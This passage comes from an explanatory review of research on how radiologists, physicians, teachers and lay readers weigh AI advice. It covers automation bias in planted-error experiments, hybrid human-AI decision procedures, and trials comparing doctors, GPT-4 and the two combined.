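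The statements were short, politically neutral and checkable on Wikipedia, and the readers were members of the public. A professional who knows facts that a search engine can't find might keep a larger advantage.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Two of the three economists had already worked on an experiment with such professionals, first reported in the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The latest version (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) dates from August 2026, but one of the study's two registry entries, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), lists trial dates of January to May 2022. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions.

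The 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, judged past cases from Stanford's hospitals. They saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so the history was private information that the AI did not have. This information can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

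Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgements of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answers. Each specialist estimated the probability of each condition after seeing the X-ray and the patient's history, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the average was above 0.5. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

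Measured against the specialists' verdict, CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to those probabilities, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4.0%, or about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The specialists also had access to the histories, which may have slightly inflated this very small gain, although the results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer.

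In this experiment, AI scores had little effect on radiologists' accuracy on average because two opposite effects offset each other. Radiologists became more accurate when CheXpert's score strongly indicated that a condition was absent. When the score was ambiguous, in the middle of the range, they were less accurate and made more wrong decisions than they did without it.

Under-reliance cannot explain this harm, because a reader who gives useful advice too little weight still gains from it, though less than she should. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also treated the AI's score as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read. They gave the score only about a quarter of its proper weight (0.26), but part of that weight went to evidence they had already used.

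An invented case shows how this can mislead. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, and the AI, which has picked up the same shadow, gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the 10% base rate, the AI's score would multiply her odds by 3.9 if she treated it as independent evidence. Even at a weight of 0.26, it multiplies them by 1.4, which raises her estimate from 20% to 26%. But if the score reflects only the shadow, which she has already taken into account, her estimate should have stayed at 20%. The real radiologists raised their estimates on average when CheXpert's score was between 0.2 and 0.6, where correct weighing would have lowered them.

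The radiologists and the lay fact-checkers thus made different errors. In the same simple model, the radiologists' weight on their own evidence was 0.87, close to correct, while the fact-checkers' was 1.6. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. This hypothesis rests on two experiments that also differed in task and AI.

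Despite these differences, both experiments point to hiding the AI's score in some cases. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to allocate the X-rays, they found that most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its score, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Among the fact-checkers, hiding the uncertain scores did almost no harm. Hiding a score can have side effects, however. In the study of selective prediction, clinicians missed more cases of disease after learning that the AI had withheld its answer.

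### Keeping the two judgements apart

An organisation can also use the AI's answer without showing it to anyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

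The researchers reconstructed the procedure from 10 existing datasets rather than running it with live teams. In these datasets, people had judged cases such as skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, hotel reviews and predictions of rearrest, with and without AI advice. For each case, the researchers took every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared these results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The comparison used more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people.

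The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points overall. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 variants. The tree did better than 11 of these, about as well as two and worse than three. All three worse results came from the fake hotel reviews, which people alone detected with 51.1% accuracy, so close to guessing that they could add little as tie-breakers.

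The tree does better because of how it resolves disagreements. When a correct AI contradicted people who had already made up their minds, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time. People's reluctance to switch helped when the AI was wrong. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the wrong AI only 47% of the time. In every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in 13, so the tree gained roughly eight right answers from the first group and lost four from the second.

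That 47% is worse than a coin toss, which suggests that the cases that misled the AI often misled the second person too, and that judgements made independently can still be wrong in the same cases.

The tree also needs an AI that is right much more often than it is wrong, as these systems were, with an average accuracy of 77%. An AI with a score near even odds is not. Berger and colleagues separate their main results by whether the AI was right, not by how confident it was, but simple arithmetic indicates what to expect. The tree gives the same answer as a majority vote among two people and the AI. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q* and all errors are independent, its accuracy is

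*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

For people who are right 62% of the time, this gives:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the tree | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 70% | 71% | 45% |
| 90% | 81% | 40% |

When the AI is right 50% of the time, the tree is exactly as accurate as one person working alone, even though it calls a second person in half of cases. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone. With readers of this quality, the tree beats both a single person and the AI only when the AI's accuracy is between 50% and about 73%. With better readers, each right 80% of the time, the upper limit rises to about 94%. The tree therefore suits skilled people who work with an AI of similar ability, and it improves accuracy little on the most ambiguous outputs.

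It also uses more labour than advice does. The share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 22% (book reviews) to 49% (fake hotel reviews), while the advised people worked alone, so part of the tree's advantage may come from the extra human opinion. A comparison that also gave the advised people a colleague to consult would be fairer. But an organisation can reserve its best people for breaking ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of readers gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the tie. Readers in the most accurate third gained 5.6 points.

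### Choosing which questions to put to a person

In both selective referral and the tree, a person receives the whole case. In peer review or law, where one case may be a long document, asking the person about a few parts might be enough. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for choosing those parts and applies it to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI scores ten aspects of each paper, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of its evidence. A person scores only some of them, and a formula combines all the available scores to predict the paper's average reviewer rating.

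In the simplest version of the rule, which assumes straight-line relationships, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

relevance² × unexplained variation

*Unexplained variation* is the variance in human scores for that aspect that the AI's scores cannot predict. *Relevance* is how strongly the unexplained part affects the final rating. If the AI rates the clarity of every paper two points too generously, a formula can subtract the two points, so there is no need to ask a person. But if the AI gives almost every paper the same score for rigour while human scores range widely, a person's answer contains information that the AI lacks, and that information is useful if rigour influences the rating.

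The size of the gap between human and AI scores is therefore a poor guide to where people are needed. The tests used up to 3,408 papers from 2019 and 2021, with scores from three inexpensive language models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Rules that chose aspects by disagreement alone or by importance alone did substantially worse than the new rule. Predictions that used human scores for only the three aspects the new rule selected were almost as accurate as those that used human scores for all ten, with a difference in average error of 0.013.

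The rule ended up selecting the same aspects for every paper. In this dataset, knowing where the AI was generally uninformative was enough to decide what to ask, and its output on a particular paper did not help. Selective referral, by contrast, uses the AI's score for each case to decide when to involve a person. In a simulation by Tan and colleagues that included distinct types of case, rules that adapted to the AI's output did help.

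The researchers had a language model extract scores for each aspect from published reviews, so no reviewer answered three questions instead of ten. The people who wrote those reviews had also given the ratings that the formula was meant to predict. Some of the close match is therefore unsurprising, and the researchers say that their error figures are probably optimistic. The result held when they took the aspect scores from one reviewer and kept that reviewer's text separate from the rating to be predicted, but the target was still reviewer opinion. The researchers treated human evaluations as the truth and tested how few of them are enough, so the study cannot show whether people judge the papers better than the AI does.

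## Experiments that plant wrong AI advice

Agarwal and colleagues varied how certain the AI was, but they showed people its real scores and did not control its mistakes. In a planted-error experiment, the researchers also choose which advice is wrong.

The method grew out of aviation research. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a flight simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. In one scenario, a message warned of an engine fire, with no hint that it might be false, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots generally shut the engine down. They also missed events that the automation did not report. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the explanation Skitka and colleagues proposed, that automated cues make people less likely to look for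 other information or to use all the information they have.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar test in radiology. Their study is one of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the categories themselves and made some wrong. The advice looked definite because it gave one category per image and no measure of confidence.

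The very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell much further among the least experienced, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, because the radiologists always saw a suggestion when they read the mammograms. If correct suggestions raised their accuracy above its usual level, part of the fall is the loss of that benefit rather than harm from wrong advice. Without judgements made before the advice, the researchers also could not use the stricter measure of automation bias, which counts only correct answers that people abandon.

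### Wrong marks and wrong labels

The mammography experiment also did not test whether a wrong suggestion from a colleague would have misled the radiologists just as much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, examined this question with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one was correct and the work deserved 2. Teachers were randomly told that the mark came from either a human colleague or an algorithmic grading system, and then gave their own mark.

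The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the deserved one. A teacher who copied the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. In the harsh version, the average gap was about 1.4 points when the suggested mark came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from the algorithm. The AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. In the lenient version, the average gap was about 1.9 for the colleague and 1.8 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

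The AI label therefore had a small effect, and only when the suggested mark was too low. Much of the problem may have little to do with AI. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks missed the deserved mark by almost half the planted error, although they could work out the right answer from the list. But no teacher marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of this gap may come from ordinary marking habits.

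Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the teachers' belief that a strict algorithm is competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their marks, and in both versions they rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague.

The suggested mark was a single number, so it too looked definite. The labels in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) also looked definite, and in that study the evidence against the AI built up gradually. The researchers recruited physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, for two experiments and analysed the answers of 223 of them. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half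 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
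| "Highly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a working drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. Their rating of the drug for these patients was still almost exactly right, but they overrated it for the patients labelled "highly sensitive". One reason may be that, guided by the label, they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients. This left a typical physician with only about three untreated patients in that group, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway.

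The physicians in the second experiment also came to believe that a useless drug worked. The AI may not have caused this mistake, since people often credit a treatment when most patients recover without it, and the experiment had no comparison group working without the AI's labels. Only the difference in results between the two kinds of patient can be attributed to the labels.

Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the AI's past accuracy, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But these physicians had a reason, because the recoveries they saw contradicted the labels.

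### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

Language models give advice in prose that can sound equally assured whether it is right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of such advice, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model then more than a year old. Half of the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

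Specialists who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice.

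If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the other three account for the whole difference, and the adjusted gap on those three was about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice. Even a physician who noticed every planted error would have lacked the correct advice that the control group received on those three cases. The trial therefore shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, but not how much worse flawed advice is than none. The wrong recommendations came without a score that might have marked them as doubtful, so they count as definite outputs.

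### Whether experience protects people

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI outputs. But an experiment needs people's unaided judgements to distinguish those who are harder to mislead from those who are simply right more often.

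In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary-care doctors, most of whom were still training as specialists. Participants decided whether each ear was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum. They first diagnosed all the images unaided, then saw them again in a new order with a probability for each diagnosis, supposedly from an AI. They did not know that one of the researchers had made up the probabilities. The right diagnosis had the highest probability for 18 images and a wrong one did for three, so the imaginary AI was right 86% of the time.

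Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The table separates the images with right advice from those with wrong advice.

| Clinical experience | Right advice: accuracy before → after | Wrong advice: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

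On the images with wrong advice, the most experienced doctors were the most accurate both before and after they saw the advice. But their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's.

Hedman and colleagues still conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often, because they use a different measure. For cases in which a doctor first gave the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice, they divide the number of right answers given up by the number kept. This ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, who gave up about 47% of these right answers, and 1.2 for the least experienced, who gave up about 55%. Experience helped doctors find the right answer more than it helped them keep it. Some doctors would probably have changed their answers on a second viewing even without advice, but no group saw the images twice without it.

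A small study of autism diagnosis found much stronger protection against wrong advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each assessed four real case histories, two of them with help from the researchers' own software. The software underlines sentences that describe autism-related behaviour and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. The researchers deliberately included cases that the software had actually got wrong. On those cases, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, while trainees were never right.

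That contrast rests on very few decisions. The published percentages are consistent with four right answers out of six for the trained clinicians and none out of four for the trainees. The trained clinicians also did slightly worse when the software was right (56%) than when it was wrong, which suggests that the cases differed in difficulty or that chance strongly affected the results. The software's suggestion looked definite because the screen showed no probabilities. Clinicians could use a slider to make the software stricter or more lenient, which could change its suggestion.

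Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect on those who were older, had no postgraduate degree or felt less confident. A school might choose teachers from the affected groups to supervise its new software. Some of the differences between groups could be due to chance, though, and years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

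### Experts who reject correct advice

Experience can also make people too slow to accept help. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 doctors who examine the oesophagus with a camera assessed 96 videos with and without an AI. They were looking for early cancer and its precursors in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the oesophagus has changed. The AI was a working research system, and its mistakes were real rather than planted.

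The study's counts cover 1,034 pairs of assessments. In 310 of them, either the doctor's unaided diagnosis or the AI's output was right, but not both.

| | Doctor's final diagnosis followed the AI | Doctor's final diagnosis did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first | 86 | 154 | 240 |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 20 cases, but kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice in 154. Experts and non-experts were about equally likely to follow wrong advice (5 of 18 cases and 15 of 52). When their own diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was correct, experts accepted the advice in 28% of cases and non-experts in 38%. The study included only four experts, so even this difference is weak evidence about experts in general. When Roser and colleagues interviewed the doctors afterwards, some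 could explain rejecting the AI's answer only by saying that it had not felt right.

The counts also complicate the idea of automation bias. When doctor and AI disagreed, the AI was right 77% of the time, so a doctor with no further evidence should have switched to its answer. Always following the AI would have been right in 85% of all cases, compared with 69% for the doctors unaided and 74% with its help. With the eardrum images, always following the made-up probabilities would likewise have given 86% accuracy instead of 75%.

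A doctor who follows an AI of this quality will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. An experiment that counts only those changes will record automation bias even if following the AI is the doctor's best available policy. The label is fairer when the person has specific evidence against the advice. The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers, and the pilots had instruments that showed a healthy engine. A doctor looking at an unclear video has much weaker grounds for rejecting the advice.

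### Training, warnings and explanations

All 44 physicians in the first ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so whether the training helped at all is unknown. Professional training may do more. Leroy and colleagues cite research in which certification and medical experience reduced agreement with incorrect advice but did not eliminate it.

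Warnings tied to individual cases have some experimental support. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

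The trial tested both warnings together, so it cannot show which one worked. A physician can use a general accuracy figure to judge how much to trust the system as a whole, while the traffic light indicates which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light is therefore a second opinion as well as a reminder to think.

That second opinion may be less useful in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, so there was no particular reason for other language models to make the same ones. A model's own mistakes often come from misleading cases or gaps in published knowledge, which could mislead other models too. In such cases, which the trial did not test, the light might be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

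The evidence on explanations is divided. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians judging radiology cases were better at identifying and correcting a model's errors when it gave the reasoning behind its diagnosis. A physician can notice when that reasoning relies on a feature the patient doesn't have.

But written reasons can discourage people from overruling the AI when they should. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw its written reasons. The recommendations looked definite, and the researchers had not planted errors in them. Evaluators who saw the reasons followed the AI more often, but they chose no better than those who saw only the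 recommendation, and they may have rejected more of the promising ideas. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in medicine, where explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

These findings may be consistent, because a radiology case contains facts against which a physician can check each step of the reasoning. An evaluator quickly screening dozens of new ventures has little to check and can easily accept a fluent argument for rejection. Explanations would then help when checking them is easier than judging the case from scratch, though none of these studies tested this directly.

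*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry as still in development, could help settle the matter. It would randomly assign teachers to mark work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade and a short reason. Some of the suggested grades would be wrong. Unlike the Greek experiment, this design would show how teachers mark without any suggestion.

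### Confident errors and uncertain ones

Most of this evidence concerns advice that looked definite. The table shows how the wrong advice appeared to the people judging it.

| Experiment | How the wrong advice looked | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Definite: one category | 12 of 50 images |
| Goulas and colleagues | Definite: one mark | All |
| Vinas and colleagues | Definite: a high or low label | All labels were meaningless |
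| First ChatGPT trial, flawed-advice group | Definite: written advice with no score | 3 of 6 cases |
| Second ChatGPT trial | Written advice, with a rating and traffic light for one group | 3 of 6 cases |
| Leroy and colleagues | Definite: a suggested diagnosis | About 10 of 42 assisted decisions |
| Hedman and colleagues | Probabilities for three diagnoses | 3 of 21 images |
| Roser and colleagues | A coloured marking, sometimes flickering | 15% of assessments |

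Only the last two studies and the second ChatGPT trial included outputs that could look uncertain, and none varied the uncertainty of wrong advice on its own. The eardrum experiment, which comes closest in format, found that people follow a wrong diagnosis even when it comes with a probability. But its main results compare right advice with wrong advice, not high probabilities with low ones. People may respond very differently to a wrong diagnosis at 90%, which is a confident error, than to one at 40% with the right diagnosis just behind it, which is an ambiguous output.

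The endoscopy AI marked suspicious tissue with a coloured patch, which sometimes stayed on the screen continuously for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered. A steady patch accompanied 82.2% of the changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. This might mean that doctors follow the AI even when its patch flickers, or only that the AI's wrong markings flickered more often than its right ones. To tell these apart, one would need to know how often doctors followed a flickering patch when they saw one.

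In the second ChatGPT trial, by contrast, physicians did better when a low rating could mark a planted error as doubtful. An output that looks uncertain may therefore be easier to resist than one that looks sure. Leroy and colleagues also cite research in which cues about an AI's uncertainty brought people's trust closer to its real accuracy.

Still, an unclear output often comes with an unclear case, in which people have less evidence of their own to rely on. When participants diagnosed the eardrum images by themselves, they felt less sure about the ones that later came with wrong advice and got only 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity might make teachers rely more on an algorithm or think harder for themselves. They found the largest effect of the AI label among humanities teachers, who usually mark work with less clear-cut answers,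 but every teacher in the experiment had a list of right and wrong answers.

A score of exactly 0.5 gives no recommendation, so readers cannot make the ordinary commission error of following wrong advice. They can still misread such a score, as the radiologists who used CheXpert did when they double-counted evidence. Overall, though, those radiologists gave the AI too little weight, as did the lay fact-checkers. The planted-error studies therefore support a warning about confident mistakes but provide little evidence about how readers handle a score near even odds. A direct test could present the same wrong diagnosis with probabilities of 55%, 75% and 95%, and measure how often people abandon a correct first answer at each level.

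### From the experiment to ordinary use

Planted-error experiments contain far more mistakes than most organisations would tolerate. This matters because the same behaviour can be helpful or harmful overall, depending on how often the AI is right. If right advice raises a reader's accuracy by *G* points, wrong advice lowers it by *L* points, and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the net effect is

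*aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*

In the eardrum experiment, *G* and *L* were both 16 points. With 86% of the advice right, the net gain was about 11 points. If half of the advice had been wrong, as in the ChatGPT trials, the gain would have been zero. The most experienced doctors gained 16 points from right advice and lost 20 from wrong advice, so the AI would have had to be right at least 56% of the time to help them. These calculations assume that people would react to each piece of advice the same way whatever the error rate.

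People who meet frequent errors may become suspicious, in which case these experiments understate how likely people are to miss a rare error. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. The study varied the overall quality of the AI, whose advice looked definite because it recommended particular candidates.

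In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 online participants to make predictions with advice from an algorithm or another person. Some had to accept the recommended prediction, and others could adjust it. The option to adjust made people more willing to choose the algorithm, but they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was least accurate, and the final predictions were worse. The recommendations were again specific predictions that looked definite. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so experts might monitor an algorithm better.

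Researchers can also plant a wrong answer in a case that both a real AI and a doctor would find easy, whereas an AI's real mistakes tend to occur in cases that are hard for people too. In the endoscopy study, the doctors' unaided diagnoses were right 73% of the time when the AI was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. Planted errors on easy cases could therefore make human oversight look more effective than it would be against an AI's own errors.

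Giving people little information about each case has the opposite effect, because they lack the private information that might let them correct the AI. The doctors in the eardrum experiment had 30 seconds with each still image and the same two-sentence history for every child. They could not question a parent or test how the eardrum moved, which is essential for detecting fluid. The physicians who treated an invented disease had no medical knowledge of it. Several Greek teachers pointed out that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they mark a student's work, but they had none of this information in the experiment.

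The stakes were also low. The teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, and a careless mark harmed no student. People responsible for a real decision may check the advice more carefully, though they may also be more tired and have less time. People still make these errors when the stakes are real. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

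## Trials that compare the AI alone, the expert alone and the two together

A three-way comparison scores the expert alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases, with whatever mistakes the AI actually makes. It can therefore show whether a doctor with an AI does better than the AI would by itself. Planted-error experiments cannot show this, because the researchers decide how often the AI is right. Many recent three-way comparisons come from medicine and use language models, which usually list possible diagnoses or next steps without probabilities, so the doctor still has to decide which items to accept.

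### Doctors with GPT-4

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed six unpublished written cases. Some could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the others had only their usual reference sources. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

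The physicians therefore had access to answers much better than their own and gained little from them. One proposed explanation was that they lacked practice at prompting the model, and about a third had never used generative AI. The trial also used only six cases. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same six to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, it scored 18.6 points higher than the physicians with GPT-4, but even a gap that large could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

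Unlike a diagnosis, which usually has one right answer, a decision about whether to treat, test or wait may have several defensible ones. Goh and colleagues studied such decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which gives the example of a 2 cm lump that doctors find by accident in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy might suit someone who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans might suit someone with a short life expectancy.

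Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians answered questions about five cases, receiving the information in stages. They scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The assisted doctors therefore scored about the same as the model, but the comparison is imprecise. The model's score came from only 25 responses, and the data are consistent with assisted doctors being anywhere from 9 points worse than the model to 7 points better. The scoring also rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones, which favours long replies. Adjusting for length reduced the estimated benefit of having GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

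The tie may not hold for models newer than GPT-4. On the same five cases, Brodeur and colleagues found a median score of 86% for o1-preview alone, compared with 41% for the physicians who had used GPT-4. They did not test physicians using o1-preview, who might have matched the model's score or fallen far below it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, changed how doctors and the model worked together. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, and criticise both sets of diagnoses. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians used this system on the six cases from the first trial. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then saw it and could revise their answers.

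| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, standard GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions, standard GPT-4 (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

The new workflow closed most of the gap, though the AI alone still had the highest average. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but with only 30 AI responses, this does not show that the two were equally good. The 75% for doctors alone comes from the first answers of the same doctors who scored 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

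This trial is close to a direct test of how well experts read an ambiguous output. The system offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, but the clinicians could submit only three of each. The researchers scored the AI alone on its three top-ranked diagnoses and the first three steps it happened to list. If the clinicians had been good at picking the best items from the longer lists, they should have beaten this crude rule, but they did not. The comparison is imperfect because the scores also covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

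When doctors answered first, the AI's advice raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Although it was instructed to ignore them, its "independent" list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such agreement is therefore only partly independent confirmation of the doctor's opinion.

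In all three trials, the doctors and the model worked from a written case. Someone else had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which details to record. The doctors therefore could not gather information that the model lacked, as they usually can from a patient, and the AI worked alone only after a person had done that work. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have an advantage on cases in this format because their training data often include similar texts.

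### When the reader is a patient

Members of the public who consult a chatbot have to decide what to tell it. In a trial at the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

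When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone were right about what care to seek 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time.

Participants often left out important details, so some of this failure happened before there was any output to interpret. The chatbots then gave a mix of good and bad suggestions, and participants often could not tell them apart. The trial therefore measures the whole conversation, not just how well participants read the replies. It does show that a model's score on complete written cases poorly predicts what an untrained reader will get from it.

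### Real patient records

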